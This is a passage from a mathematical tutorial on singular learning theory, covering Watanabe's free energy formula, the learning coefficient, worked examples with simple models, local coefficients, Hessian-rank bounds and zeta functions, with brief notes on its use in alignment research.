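# The algebraic geometry and Bayesian statistics needed for singular learning theory

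## What singular learning theory says and why it is hard to enter

Singular learning theory is a branch of mathematical statistics that describes how Bayesian learning behaves, as the amount of data grows, in models where many different parameter settings give exactly the same predictions. Neural networks are the best-known example; others include mixture models, hidden Markov models and matrix factorisations. The Japanese mathematician Sumio Watanabe started the theory in the late 1990s. Classical statistics penalises a model's complexity at a rate of half its parameter count. Watanabe's central result replaces that number with the learning coefficient λ, which depends on the geometry of the best parameter settings and is often much smaller. Since about 2022, a group of researchers in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems do what their designers intend, has used λ to study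 how structure forms inside neural networks during training.

### The basic objects, for one Gaussian mean

A parametric model is a family of probability distributions $p(x\mid w)$, one for each value of a parameter $w$, which is a list of $d$ real numbers. For example, suppose someone measures the same quantity $n$ times with an instrument whose errors have variance 1. The model is a normal distribution with unknown mean $w$ and variance 1, so $d=1$. The measurements $X_1,\dots,X_n$ come from an unknown true distribution $q(x)$. If $q(x)$ is also normal, with variance 1 and mean $w_0$, then $p(x\mid w_0)=q(x)$, and statisticians call the true distribution realisable by the model.

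A Bayesian begins with a prior $\varphi(w)$, a probability density over parameters chosen before seeing any data. Multiplying the prior by the likelihood of the data and rescaling gives the posterior, the density over parameters given the data. With a standard normal prior, the posterior for the mean is also normal, with centre $n\bar X/(n+1)$ and variance $1/(n+1)$, where $\bar X$ is the average of the $n$ measurements. After 99 measurements, the posterior's standard deviation is 0.1.

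The Kullback–Leibler divergence from the true distribution to the model measures how wrong a given $w$ is:

$$K(w)=\int q(x)\log\frac{q(x)}{p(x\mid w)}\,dx .$$

The Kullback–Leibler divergence from the true distribution to the model is zero where the two match and positive elsewhere. For a normal model with unknown mean $w$, true mean $w_0$ and variance 1, it equals $(w-w_0)^2/2$, a parabola that touches zero only at $w_0$.

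The Fisher information measures how quickly the predictions change as the parameter moves. With $d$ parameters it is a $d\times d$ matrix whose entries are the averages of $\partial_i\log p\;\partial_j\log p$. At a parameter that reproduces the true distribution, it equals the matrix of second derivatives of $K$, which gives the curvature of the bowl. For the normal mean it is the number 1. A zero eigenvalue means that moving the parameter in some direction changes no prediction to first order.

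Last comes the free energy, a name from physics for minus the logarithm of the marginal likelihood:

$$F_n=-\log\int \varphi(w)\prod_{i=1}^n p(X_i\mid w)\,dw .$$

The quantity inside the logarithm is the probability that the model and its prior together gave to the data before anyone picked a parameter. *Recent Advances in Algebraic Geometry and Bayesian Statistics* (Watanabe, 2022) explains why this probability matters. The average of $F_n$ over datasets equals a constant that does not depend on the model or prior, plus the divergence from the true distribution of the whole dataset to the one the model and prior predicted. A lower average free energy therefore means a better prediction of the data as a whole.

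For the normal mean the integral has an exact answer, which completing the square gives in a few lines. Write $L_n(w)$ for the average loss on the data, $-\frac1n\sum_i\log p(X_i\mid w)$. Then

$$F_n = nL_n(\bar X)+\tfrac12\log(n+1)+\frac{n\bar X^2}{2(n+1)} .$$

The first term is the loss of the best-fitting parameter, and the third converges to the constant $w_0^2/2$. The middle term is the extra loss from not knowing the mean in advance. It keeps growing with $n$ whatever the true mean is, from 2.3 at $n=100$ to 4.6 at $n=10{,}000$.

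### The regular case

That middle term generalises. Statisticians call a model regular when it has exactly one best parameter and the Fisher information there is invertible, and for a regular model with $d$ parameters

$$F_n = nL_n(\hat w)+\frac d2\log n+O_p(1),$$

where $\hat w$ is the parameter that fits the data best and $O_p(1)$ stands for a random remainder that stays bounded as $n$ grows. Dropping the remainder leaves the Bayesian information criterion, or BIC, which statisticians use to choose between models. Every parameter costs half a $\log n$.

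*Math for AI Safety* (Levine, 2026), a survey that invites mathematicians into the subject, gives a derivation that uses the shape of the bowl in two steps. First, as $n$ grows, the likelihood of any wrong parameter becomes negligible, so only a small neighbourhood of the best parameter contributes to the integral. This step needs the best parameter to be a single isolated point. Second, replacing the log likelihood in that neighbourhood with its second-order expansion gives a Gaussian integral with the value $(2\pi/n)^{d/2}\det I(w_0)^{-1/2}$ up to factors that stay bounded, where $I(w_0)$ is the Fisher information. Minus the logarithm of that is $\frac d2\log n$ plus constants. This step needs the bowl to be quadratic in every direction, because one flat direction makes the determinant zero and the formula then divides by zero. In geometric terms, the posterior settles into a $d$-dimensional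 ball of radius about $n^{-1/2}$, which has volume of order $n^{-d/2}$.

### One hidden unit is enough to break it

Now take about the smallest neural network possible. It has one input $x$, one hidden unit and an output $y=a\tanh(bx)$ plus normal noise of variance 1, so the parameters are $a$ and $b$ and $d=2$. Suppose the true function is zero, so that $y$ is pure noise. Then

$$K(a,b)=\tfrac12\,a^2\;\mathbb E\!\left[\tanh^2(bx)\right],$$

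which vanishes whenever $a=0$ (the output weight is off) or $b=0$ (the unit receives no signal). The best parameters fill both coordinate axes of the plane, and the axes cross at the origin.

Both steps of the derivation now fail, because no optimal point is isolated and the Fisher information has a zero eigenvalue at every optimal point. The zero eigenvalue arises because the derivatives of the output with respect to $a$ and $b$ are $\tanh(bx)$ and $ax/\cosh^2(bx)$. The first is zero on the line $b=0$ and the second on the line $a=0$. At the origin the whole matrix is zero. Near the origin, $K$ is approximately $\tfrac12\mathbb E[x^2]\,a^2b^2$, which has no quadratic part. The origin, where the two lines cross, is a singularity in the geometric sense, because no smooth change of coordinates turns a cross into a single line.

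If the true function is not zero, so that $a_0$ and $b_0$ are both nonzero, the trouble mostly goes away. Because tanh is odd, $(-a_0,-b_0)$ gives the same function as $(a_0,b_0)$, so there are two best points. This makes the model singular by the strict definition, but it is harmless because each point sits in an ordinary bowl and the second one only shifts the free energy by a constant. *VI for BNNs via Resolution of Singularities* (2023), a paper on approximating the posteriors of Bayesian neural networks, has contour plots of this model's posterior, with a different true $(a_0,b_0)$ in each row and a different sample size in each column.

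Singularities also arise when the true function is not zero, as long as the network has more hidden units than it needs. If we add a second hidden unit to the example and the true function needs only one, the fit is exact when the spare unit outputs nothing, which gives the same cross as before. The fit is also exact when both units use the same $b$ and split the output weight between them in any proportion, which gives a line of solutions. A network with many spare units has many such sets of solutions. A singularity also affects learning at finite sample sizes when the truth is near it but not on it, a case that Watanabe and Amari studied early on in *The Effect of Singularities in a Learning Machine*.

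Some of a network's freedom is less interesting. With ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs and pass positive ones through, one can always scale up the weights into a unit and scale down the weights out of it by the same factor without changing the network's output. In *Singular Learning Theory with Daniel Murfet*, an interview with Filan, Murfet, a mathematician at the University of Melbourne, said the subject would be a technicality if these scaling symmetries were the only freedom. It is interesting because different solutions in the same network have different amounts of freedom.

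Much of textbook statistics does not hold for a model like this. *Overview of Singular Learning Theory* lists some of the results that fail: the Cramér–Rao bound on the accuracy of estimators, the bell-shaped distribution of the maximum likelihood estimate, and the BIC as an approximation to the free energy.

### Watanabe's two results

Watanabe proved replacements for the regular formulas that hold for singular models as well. The first concerns the free energy:

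$$F_n = nL_n(w_0)+\lambda\log n-(m-1)\log\log n+O_p(1).$$

Here $w_0$ is any best parameter, $\lambda$ is the learning coefficient, and the multiplicity $m$ is a whole number between 1 and $d$. The learning coefficient is the exponent that sets how fast the prior volume of near-optimal parameters shrinks as the tolerance tightens. In simple cases, $\lambda$ is half the number of directions in which one can leave the set of best parameters, according to *Deep Learning is Singular, and That's Good* (Wei, Murfet and colleagues, 2020). A regular model has $\lambda=d/2$ and $m=1$, which gives the old formula.

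The second result concerns prediction. The Bayesian predicts new data with the average of $p(x\mid w)$ over the posterior, and the generalisation error $G_n$ is the divergence from the true distribution to that average. When the truth is realisable,

$$\mathbb E[G_n]=\frac{\lambda}{n}+o\!\left(\frac1n\right),$$

where the last term shrinks faster than $1/n$. The two results are close relatives. Watanabe (2024), in *Review and Prospect of Algebraic Research in Equivalent Framework*, a review for physicists, shows that the average generalisation error equals the average rise in free energy from one more data point, less the entropy of the true distribution. The step from $\lambda\log n$ to $\lambda\log(n+1)$ is about $\lambda/n$.

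For the normal mean, λ is ½, so the expected error after 100 measurements is about 0.005. For the tanh unit, when the true function is zero, λ is also ½ and $m$ is 2. The BIC penalty for that model's two parameters is $\log n$, while the penalty in Watanabe's formula is $\tfrac12\log n-\log\log n$. At $n=10{,}000$ these penalties are 9.2 and 2.4, a difference equivalent to a factor of about 900 in the marginal likelihood, ignoring bounded terms. The expected generalisation error is half of what the parameter count gives.

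This gap is why people who work on deep learning took an interest. In *Singular Learning Theory and AI Safety*, a talk to safety researchers, Hoogland (2025) pointed out that the classical Bayesian formula predicts that a network with a billion parameters will generalise badly, but in practice networks generalise well. A λ far below half a billion would remove the contradiction, which is a reason to measure λ in real networks. A low λ would not by itself explain why they generalise well, because the theorem covers Bayesian prediction and engineers train networks by gradient descent.

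The theorems require the divergence $K$ to be real-analytic, meaning that a power series describes it near every point, and the parameters to lie in a bounded region. Near the optimum, the variance of the log likelihood ratio between the true distribution and the model must also stay within a constant multiple of its mean. The coefficient λ depends on the model, the true distribution and the prior together. In the tanh example, changing the true function from zero to something else raises λ from ½ to 1. The prior usually matters less, though Watanabe notes that Jeffreys' prior, a standard "objective" choice, is an exception. It is zero at singularities, and with it λ is at least $d/2$, so the advantage of a smaller λ disappears.

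### Where the theory came from and how alignment took it up

The free energy formula appeared in Watanabe (1999), *Algebraic Analysis for Singular Statistical Estimation*. Neural networks were already the motivating case, and the paper describes an algorithm for computing λ. Ten years later Watanabe collected the theory in a monograph, *Algebraic Geometry and Statistical Learning Theory*, and in 2018 he published a second book, *Mathematical Theory of Bayesian Statistics*. Newcomers will see them called "the grey book" and "the green book", as in Daniel Filan's Alignment Forum wiki entry *Singular Learning Theory*. For most of that time the community was tiny. When Murfet first looked at the subject, he found Watanabe, his students and a few collaborators, mostly in Japan.

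Singular learning theory came into alignment through Murfet. He told Filan in 2024 that Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel had written to ask whether the theory had any bearing on alignment. Murfet at first answered no, but changed his mind after reading more of the alignment literature. By the middle of 2023 he had sketched an analogy with developmental biology, and Oldenziel, Jesse Hoogland, Stan van Wingerden and some of Murfet's students turned it into a research programme called developmental interpretability, which studies how structure forms in a network during training.

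The analogy comes from the free energy formula. One can divide the parameter space into regions, each with its own best loss $L(w_k)$ and its own coefficient $\lambda_k$. Watanabe shows that the total free energy is, to leading order, the smallest of the regional values $nL(w_k)+\lambda_k\log n$, and that nearly all the posterior lies in the region with that smallest value. As an invented example, suppose one region has $\lambda=5$, and another has $\lambda=10$ but a loss lower by 0.01 per data point. The second region's better fit lowers its free energy by $0.01n$ relative to the first, while its extra complexity raises it by $5\log n$. The posterior therefore concentrates in the simpler region until there are about 4,200 data points, then jumps to the other. Watanabe and the alignment researchers both call such a jump a phase transition. If training by gradient descent does something similar,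 a network should acquire its internal structure in stages, and a running estimate of $\lambda$ should show when.

Nobody has proved that it does. Hoogland describes the strategy as modelling gradient descent as an idealised Bayesian process, deriving predictions, and seeing whether they come true. Murfet was also careful on this point, and added that the lower-order terms of the formula might hide the jumps even in toy systems. But he reported that transformers of about three million parameters, trained on language, go through four or five stages that the loss curve mostly does not show. Two years later, Levine still describes the evidence from tracking λ as coming from relatively small networks with preliminary validation, though related estimators have picked out tens of thousands of candidate structures in a language model with a billion parameters. More importantly for safety, he also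 points out that the theorems don't guarantee that the solution with the smallest λ is the one the designers wanted. It could as easily be a shortcut that matches the intended behaviour on the training data and fails elsewhere.

Watanabe now writes about alignment, and the first difficulty he raises follows from the tanh example. In a classical model each parameter has a definite role, so one can see from the fitted values why the model answers as it does. Parameter roles are not unique in a singular model, so one cannot tell from the weights whether the network learned what its designer intended.

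### The barrier

Readers who start with the theory's founding text, Watanabe's *Algebraic Geometry and Statistical Learning Theory* (2009), have to get through chapters on singularity theory, algebraic geometry, zeta functions and empirical processes, in that order, before reaching learning theory proper in chapter 6. Singularity theory and algebraic geometry supply a change of coordinates that turns $K$, however complicated, into a product of powers. Zeta functions then give λ and $m$ from those powers. Empirical process theory controls the random difference between the loss on the data and the true loss. This difference is hard to control here because the natural way of scaling it gives 0/0 at the best parameters.

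The book introduces all of this for newcomers, and Shaowei Lin, reviewing it for *Mathematical Reviews*, called it "a pleasure to read", but he had written his doctorate on the subject. Loménie, in a review of *Algebraic Geometry and Statistical Learning Theory* for a pattern recognition audience, thought that ordinary practitioners would need a lot of time to master it. He expected the theory to need investigation by "a small, dedicated team worldwide", which fairly describes the next decade. Murfet, an algebraic geometer by training, still had to learn the statistics and the empirical processes. When he first opened the book, he thought geometry could not possibly be useful for statistics, so he shut it and came back later.

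One can estimate λ with almost none of this background. *A Widely Applicable Bayesian Information Criterion* (2012), also by Watanabe, includes a method that doesn't require knowing the true distribution. One raises the likelihood to a small power $\beta=1/\log n$, which flattens the posterior, and draws parameters from that flattened posterior. On average, the total loss $nL_n$ of those draws exceeds its minimum by $\lambda\log n$, to leading order.

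The normal mean model provides a quick check. With a flat prior, the flattened posterior is normal with variance $1/(n\beta)=\log n/n$. The excess loss at $w$ is $\frac n2(w-\bar X)^2$, so its average over this posterior is $\tfrac12\log n$. Dividing by $\log n$ gives the correct value, ½.

For a neural network, the draws come from stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics, which is minibatch gradient descent with Gaussian noise added at every step. The sampler stays near the solution that training reached, so it estimates the local learning coefficient, which is the same exponent for that neighbourhood alone. Anyone who can train a network can run the sampler, and the code doesn't use singularities, zeta functions or manifolds.

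So how much mathematics a researcher needs depends on the job at hand. These are the jobs:

1. Define the learning coefficient as a rate at which volume shrinks, and find it for functions simple enough to integrate directly.
2. Compute λ and $m$ for a small model by resolving its singularities.
3. Look up the coefficient of a model that somebody has already solved, or bound it.
4. Follow the proof of the free energy formula well enough to see which assumption does what.
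5. Compare models on real data, with Watanabe's criteria or with cross-validation.
6. Translate between the statistical vocabulary and that of statistical physics, where much of the theory's language comes from.
7. Check whether the theorems' assumptions hold for a particular neural network.
8. Run the sampling estimator on a trained network, and notice when the number it returns is wrong.

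## Defining the learning coefficient by volume

Defining λ, the first job on that list, takes only calculus. Fix a small tolerance ε and ask how much of the prior sits on parameters whose divergence $K$ from the true distribution is at most ε:

$$v(\varepsilon)=\int_{\{K(w)\le\varepsilon\}}\varphi(w)\,dw .$$

This volume goes to zero along with ε. If $K$ is real-analytic and the prior is smooth and positive, it does so in one particular way:

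$$v(\varepsilon)\sim c\,\varepsilon^{\lambda}\left(\log\tfrac1\varepsilon\right)^{m-1},$$

where $c$ is a positive constant and the ratio of the two sides tends to 1. The exponent λ is the learning coefficient and the whole number $m$ is the multiplicity.

Calculus is enough to state this definition and apply it to easy examples, but the proof that every analytic $K$ behaves this way uses resolution of singularities. So does the proof that λ is always rational, as Furman and Lau (2024) point out in *Estimating the Local Learning Coefficient at Scale*. The result can fail when $K$ is smooth but not analytic. For example, $e^{-1/w^2}$ is smooth but not analytic at zero, and its near-optimal volume is of order $1/\sqrt{\log(1/\varepsilon)}$, which shrinks more slowly than any power of ε.

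### Some losses to integrate by hand

For $K=w^2$ with a uniform prior on $[-1,1]$, the near-optimal parameters are those with $|w|\le\sqrt\varepsilon$, so $v(\varepsilon)=\sqrt\varepsilon$, which gives λ = ½ and $m=1$. For $K=w^4$ the condition is $|w|\le\varepsilon^{1/4}$, so λ = ¼. Both functions have a single best parameter, but a larger share of the prior is near-optimal for the function with the smaller λ. At $\varepsilon=10^{-8}$, that share is one hundredth for $w^4$ and one ten-thousandth for $w^2$.

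Now take $K=a^2b^2$ on the square $[-1,1]^2$, which is the shape of the tanh unit's divergence near the origin, up to a constant. Write $t=\sqrt\varepsilon$, so that near-optimal means $|ab|\le t$. By symmetry it is enough to look at the quarter where $a$ and $b$ are both positive. If $a\le t$, every $b$ will do, which contributes $t$. For larger $a$ we need $b\le t/a$, and integrating $t/a$ from $t$ to 1 contributes $t\log(1/t)$. Altogether

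$$v(\varepsilon)=\sqrt\varepsilon\left(1+\log\tfrac{1}{\sqrt\varepsilon}\right).$$

For small ε this is about $\tfrac12\sqrt\varepsilon\,\log(1/\varepsilon)$, so λ = ½ and $m=2$. The logarithm arises because each tenfold range of $a$ between $t$ and 1 adds the same area, so the range from 0.01 to 0.1 adds as much as the range from 0.1 to 1.

The logarithm also makes λ hard to measure. The volume is about 0.056 at $\varepsilon=10^{-4}$ and 0.0079 at $10^{-6}$, so the slope between these points on logarithmic axes is 0.43, well below the true λ of ½. Going to smaller tolerances barely helps, because the slope at ε is $\tfrac12 L/(1+L)$ with $L=\log(1/\sqrt\varepsilon)$, which does not reach 0.49 until ε is around $3\times10^{-43}$. Fitting the logarithmic factor along with the power solves the problem, but requires knowing $m$.

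Changing the example to $K=a^2b^4$ on the same square removes the logarithm. The volume becomes $2\varepsilon^{1/4}-\sqrt\varepsilon$, so λ = ¼ and $m=1$. The best parameters are still the two axes, but $K$ rises as the fourth power of the distance from the line $b=0$ and as the square of the distance from $a=0$, so nearly all the near-optimal volume lies along $b=0$. For $K=a^2b^2$, the rise is equally fast away from both lines, which produces the logarithm. In general, when $K$ is a product of functions of separate variables, λ is the smallest of their volume exponents, and ties for the smallest raise $m$. When $K$ is a sum of such functions, the volume exponents add, so $a^2+b^4$ has λ = ¾. The product rule is more useful because blowing up, the subject of the next section, turns every $K$ into a product.

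### From volume to free energy

The volume definition gives the $\lambda\log n$ in Watanabe's formula almost at once, if we pretend for a moment that the data are not random. Replace the likelihood of $n$ data points, relative to the truth, with its typical size $e^{-nK(w)}$. The marginal likelihood is then the integral of $e^{-nK(w)}$ over the prior, and grouping parameters by their value of $K$ turns it into an integral over ε:

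$$\int e^{-nK(w)}\varphi(w)\,dw=\int_0^\infty e^{-n\varepsilon}\,dv(\varepsilon).$$

The factor $e^{-n\varepsilon}$ is close to 1 for ε well below $1/n$ and negligible for ε well above it. So the integral is roughly $v(1/n)$, the prior volume of parameters that $n$ data points cannot tell apart from the truth. To be more exact, substitute $s=n\varepsilon$ and keep the leading term:

$$\int_0^\infty e^{-n\varepsilon}\,dv(\varepsilon)\approx c\,\Gamma(\lambda+1)\,n^{-\lambda}(\log n)^{m-1}.$$

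Here Γ is the gamma function, which contributes only a constant. Taking the negative logarithm gives $\lambda\log n-(m-1)\log\log n$ plus a constant, as in the theorem.

For $a^2b^2$ at $n=10{,}000$, this approximation gives 3.20 with the constant included, while the integral itself gives 3.01. The gap shrinks only as $1/\log n$.

The short derivation leaves out the randomness of the data. *Introduction to Singular Learning Theory*, a set of notes by the mathematician Edmund Lau, describes the integral of $e^{-nK}$ as the deterministic version of the marginal likelihood. With real data, $K(w)$ is replaced by $K_n(w)$, the sample average of $\log q(X_i)/p(X_i\mid w)$, which equals $K(w)$ only in expectation.

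In the normal mean model, $nK$ is ½ at a distance $1/\sqrt n$ from the true mean, while the random part of $nK_n$ is, up to sign, a standard normal variable ξ. The noise is therefore as large as the signal in the region that dominates the integral. Completing the square shows that the noise changes the free energy by $-\xi^2/2$, which stays bounded as $n$ grows, so the $\tfrac12\log n$ term remains. For a regular model with $d$ parameters, Levine gives the random part as minus half a chi-squared variable with $d$ degrees of freedom.

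When $K$ is singular, we cannot complete the square, so we use empirical process theory to control the random part along the whole set of best parameters, including the points where the set crosses itself.

### The local learning coefficient

Training a network gives one parameter $w^*$, and exploring the rest of the parameter space is infeasible. In *The Local Learning Coefficient*, Lau, Furman and colleagues (2023) therefore apply the same definition inside a small ball around $w^*$, where $w^*$ must have the lowest average loss $L$. The local learning coefficient $\lambda(w^*)$ is the exponent of ε in the volume of points in the ball whose loss is within ε of $L(w^*)$, as ε goes to zero. Since $L$ and $K$ differ by a constant and the definition uses only loss relative to $L(w^*)$, $w^*$ need not reproduce the true distribution or be the best parameter overall.

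The local coefficient can differ between best parameters of the same model. For $K = a^2b^4$, the point $(0,\tfrac12)$ has λ = ½, because $K$ is quadratic in $a$ there and flat in $b$, while the point $(\tfrac12,0)$ has λ = ¼. Shaowei Lin proved in *Ideal-Theoretic Strategies for Asymptotic Approximation of Marginal Likelihood Integrals* (2010) that the global coefficient is the minimum of the local ones, here ¼. A single local coefficient is therefore an upper bound on the global λ, as *Learning Coefficients in Semi-Regular Models* (2024) points out, and finding the exact value requires checking every best parameter.

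This matters when someone compares a local measurement with a theorem about the global coefficient. Furman and Lau did so for deep linear networks, whose global coefficients are known. They measured at one randomly chosen best parameter, and said they expected the result to be close to the global coefficient but did not know that it was.

The exponent can also depend on the ball's radius. Around $(0,\tfrac12)$, a ball of radius 0.1 gives ½, but one of radius 0.6 reaches the line $b=0$ and gives ¼. Enlarging the ball can never raise the exponent, as *Almost Bayesian* (2025) notes, because the larger ball contains the smaller one. Muta and Imaizumi (2026), in *Singularity-Induced Local Complexity for High-Dimensional Learning Models*, remove the dependence on radius by letting it shrink to zero, and they prove that the limit always exists. Lau and colleagues instead assume that no equally good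 parameter in the ball has a lower coefficient than $w^*$.

The definition breaks down at a saddle point, where the gradient of the loss is zero but some direction leads downhill. The set of nearby parameters with loss at most $L(w^*)+\varepsilon$ then includes everything on the downhill side, so its volume does not shrink to zero as $\varepsilon$ does, and there is no exponent to measure. Networks can spend long stretches of training near saddles. One possible fix is to count only parameters whose loss is within $\varepsilon$ of the saddle's, above or below. Levine lists finding the right definition as an open problem.

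Unlike most measures of flatness, the local coefficient does not change under a smooth, invertible change of variables. Lau and colleagues show that near $w^*$ the new volume lies between two constant multiples of the old one, and constant multiples do not affect the exponent λ. If $K=w^2$ and $u=10w$, the curvature falls by a factor of 100 and the near-optimal interval becomes ten times as long, but λ is still ½. Rescaling the weights of a ReLU network is a change of this kind.

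### How far the informal pictures hold

Outside the textbooks, people usually describe λ with a slogan, most often that λ (more precisely, 2λ) is the "effective number of parameters" or "effective dimension". *DSLT 0. Distilling Singular Learning Theory* (Carroll, 2023), an introduction for alignment researchers, presents it this way.

For a regular model, 2λ equals the number of parameters, and in many singular models it still counts the constrained directions in parameter space. In rank-$r$ regression, where only $r$ directions affect the predictions, Rao finds λ = $r/2$ in *Evidence Slopes and Effective Dimension in Singular Linear Models*. *Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition* (2023) gives a nonlinear example, a network that compresses six inputs into two hidden dimensions. Its weight vectors form a pentagon in some solutions and a hexagon in others.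 The hexagon constrains two more weights and one more bias than the pentagon, and λ rises from 7 to 8.5, or 1/2 for each additional constrained parameter.

When a parameter matters only weakly, 2λ is no longer a literal count of parameters. *Loss Landscape Degeneracy and Stagewise Development in Transformers* (2024) gives the contributions to λ as ½ for a quadratic direction, ¼ for a quartic one, and 0 for an unused one, so $w^4$ has half an effective parameter. For $a^2b^2$, 2λ is 1, but neither $a$ nor $b$ is by itself the single effective parameter.

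Muta and Imaizumi give some support for the phrase outside Bayesian statistics. They bound the number of balls of radius τ needed to cover the loss functions near a best parameter. The exponent in their bound is 2λ, where a classical bound would have the number of parameters, but their bound only holds for τ above a certain threshold.

"Effective dimension" also has another meaning. *Rethinking Parameter Counting in Deep Models* (2020) computes "effective dimensionality" by summing $h/(h+\alpha)$ over the eigenvalues $h$ of the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss, where $\alpha$ is a constant that the researcher chooses. The loss $w^4$ has effective dimensionality zero at its minimum because its second derivative is zero there. Two papers can therefore correctly report different effective dimensions for the same network.

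Carroll's readers also complained that contrasting parameter counting with computing λ is unfair to classical learning theory. One correctly pointed out that VC theory, a standard framework for bounding generalisation error, counts the distinct behaviours a model can produce and never relied on the number of parameters. The contrast is with the BIC, which does use the number of parameters.

Counting the directions that are not flat gives a better picture of λ than counting the flat ones. The loss is smooth and reaches its minimum on the set of best parameters, so it grows at most as the square of the distance from that set. Every point within some multiple of $\sqrt\varepsilon$ of the set then has loss within $\varepsilon$ of the minimum. If $k$ independent directions lead out of the set, these points fill a volume of order at least $\varepsilon^{k/2}$, so λ is at most $k/2$. It equals $k/2$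 when the loss is quadratic in all $k$ directions, and is smaller when the loss is flatter, as with $w^4$.

Counting flat directions gives the wrong λ at a crossing. At the origin of $a^2b^2$, moving along $a$ alone or $b$ alone leaves the loss unchanged, so both directions would count as free and λ would be 0. But moving along both at once raises the loss, and λ is actually ½.

The "broad basin" picture is right in the limit ε → 0 but can be badly wrong at larger ε. Compare the very shallow quadratic $10^{-6}w^2$ with $w^4$. The quadratic has the larger λ, so its near-optimal set is eventually smaller. But up to a shared factor of 2, the volumes are $1000\sqrt\varepsilon$ for the quadratic and $\varepsilon^{1/4}$ for the quartic, so the quadratic's is larger until ε falls below $10^{-12}$. Since $n$ data points correspond to a tolerance of about $1/n$, a Bayesian would need around a trillion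 of them before the function with the smaller λ had the larger volume.

The breadth of a minimum at a realistic tolerance therefore depends on the constant $c$ as well as on λ. *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random* (2025) estimates the local volume instead of λ, using a method that works far from a minimum and needs few samples. But a volume, unlike an exponent, changes when one rescales the weights.

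The logarithm of the Hessian's determinant, an older measure of breadth, fails on singular models for the same reason that the derivation of the BIC does.

The information-theoretic picture is the most accurate, since it restates the definition. Picking out a set that holds a fraction $v$ of the prior takes $-\log_2 v$ bits, so when $m=1$ and ε is small, halving ε takes λ more bits. For $a^2b^2$ at $\varepsilon=10^{-4}$, halving ε takes 0.41 more bits. This number rises slowly towards ½ as ε shrinks, because of the logarithmic factor in the volume.

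The trouble starts when people read these bits as the complexity of the function the network has learned. Lau and colleagues built an example against this. Let $f_1$ be the identity function and $f_2$ a random lookup table, and let the model with one parameter $w$ in $[0,1]$ compute

$$f(x,w)=w^8f_1(x)+(1-w^8)f_2(x).$$

If the truth is the lookup table, the best parameter is $w=0$, the loss grows as $w^{16}$ and λ = 1/16. If the truth is the identity, the best parameter is $w=1$ and λ = ½. The lookup table is much more complicated than the identity, yet this model needs fewer bits to reach it. So λ measures how much of this parameter space gives nearly the right answer, and another architecture could reverse the order. Lau and colleagues call their example contrived and suspect that the two kinds of complexity may agree in real networks, but they leave the question open.

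Another of Carroll's readers wondered whether the definition needs continuous volumes, since weights in actual networks have finite precision and one could instead count the bit strings that produce each function. This count gives the number of exact solutions, but it can't distinguish $w^2$ from $w^4$. On any grid that contains zero, each has one exact solution, and they differ only in how many near-solutions surround it.

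### Hessian rank is only a floor

The rank of the Hessian, its number of nonzero eigenvalues, is an attractive shortcut because it needs only linear algebra. Muta and Imaizumi prove that at any local minimum of an analytic loss

$$\tfrac12\operatorname{rank}\nabla^2L(w^*)\le\lambda(w^*).$$

The proof uses the splitting lemma from singularity theory. For a Hessian of rank $r$, the lemma provides coordinates near $w^*$ in which the loss above its minimum is $y_1^2+\dots+y_r^2+g(z)$, where $z$ denotes the remaining coordinates and $g$ has no quadratic part. Because $w^*$ is a minimum, $g$ cannot be negative. Any point whose loss is within $\varepsilon$ of the minimum therefore satisfies $y_1^2+\dots+y_r^2\le\varepsilon$, so the volume of these points is at most of order $\varepsilon^{r/2}$.

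The bound can be strict, as $a^2b^2$ shows along the $a$ axis. At $(\tfrac12,0)$ the Hessian has one nonzero entry, so half its rank is ½, which equals λ. At the origin all its entries are zero, so the bound is 0, but λ is still ½. Using the rank would suggest that the model loses a whole parameter at the origin, when only the multiplicity changes, from 1 to 2. The table lists λ between its lower bound, half the Hessian rank, and its upper bound, half the number of directions leading out of the best set.

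| Loss and point | Half the Hessian rank | λ | Half the directions out | $m$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $w^2$ at 0 | ½ | ½ | ½ | 1 |
| $w^4$ at 0 | 0 | ¼ | ½ | 1 |
| $a^2b^2$ at $(\tfrac12,0)$ | ½ | ½ | ½ | 1 |
| $a^2b^2$ at the origin | 0 | ½ | ½ | 2 |
| $a^2b^4$ at $(0,\tfrac12)$ | ½ | ½ | ½ | 1 |
| $a^2b^4$ at $(\tfrac12,0)$ | 0 | ¼ | ½ | 1 |

*The Hessian rank bounds the learning coefficient*, a LessWrong post from 2024, proves a different ceiling that also uses only the rank:

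$$\lambda\le\frac r2+\frac{d-r}4 .$$

At a minimum, the loss cannot have a leading cubic term in the directions where the Hessian vanishes. It is therefore at most quartic in those directions, and each of them adds at most ¼ to λ. For $a^2b^2$ at the origin, this bound is exactly ½. For large networks, the range of possible values is wide. With a million parameters and a Hessian of rank 10,000, λ could be anywhere from 5,000 to 252,500.

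Half the rank of the Hessian is a lower bound on λ when the rank is exact and is computed at an exact minimum, but neither condition holds for a trained network. Suppose training on $w^4$ stops at $w=0.01$. The second derivative there is 0.0012, so counting every nonzero eigenvalue gives rank 1 and an estimate of ½, twice the true λ. We therefore have to choose a cutoff below which an eigenvalue counts as zero, and the estimate depends on that choice. These problems may be why *investigating the learning coefficient of modular addition*, a study of small networks that learn to add modulo a prime, found that Hessian-eigenvalue estimates tended to be too high.

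## Computing the coefficient by resolving singularities

The Hessian gives only a range for λ. In the examples where we found λ exactly, $K$ was already a product or a sum of powers of separate variables. For any other $K$, we change coordinates until $K$ becomes a product of powers, then compute λ from the exponents.

### The zeta function and its largest pole

The volume $v(\varepsilon)$ is awkward to follow through a change of coordinates, because the region $K\le\varepsilon$ can have a complicated shape. Watanabe works instead with the zeta function

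$$\zeta(z)=\int K(w)^z\,\varphi(w)\,dw ,$$

where $z$ is a complex number. Take one variable, $K=w^{2k}$, with a uniform prior on $[-1,1]$. Then

$$\zeta(z)=\int_0^1 w^{2kz}\,dw=\frac1{2kz+1}.$$

The integral converges only when the real part of $z$ is above $-1/(2k)$. At $z=-1/(2k)$ the integrand is $1/w$, whose integral diverges. But the formula on the right is defined for every other $z$, so it extends ζ to the whole complex plane except for a pole at that point. The pole is at −½ for $w^2$ and −¼ for $w^4$, which are minus the values of λ that we found from volumes.

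This is not a coincidence. Grouping parameters by their value of $K$ gives $\zeta(z)=\int\varepsilon^z\,dv(\varepsilon)$. If $v(\varepsilon)=c\,\varepsilon^\lambda$ for ε up to 1, the integral is $c\lambda/(z+\lambda)$, which has its pole at −λ. A smaller correction to the volume, such as a term in $\varepsilon^{\lambda'}$ with λ′ larger than λ, adds a pole at −λ′, further to the left. So the largest pole comes from the leading term of the volume. If the volume also has a factor $(\log\frac1\varepsilon)^{m-1}$, the relevant integral is

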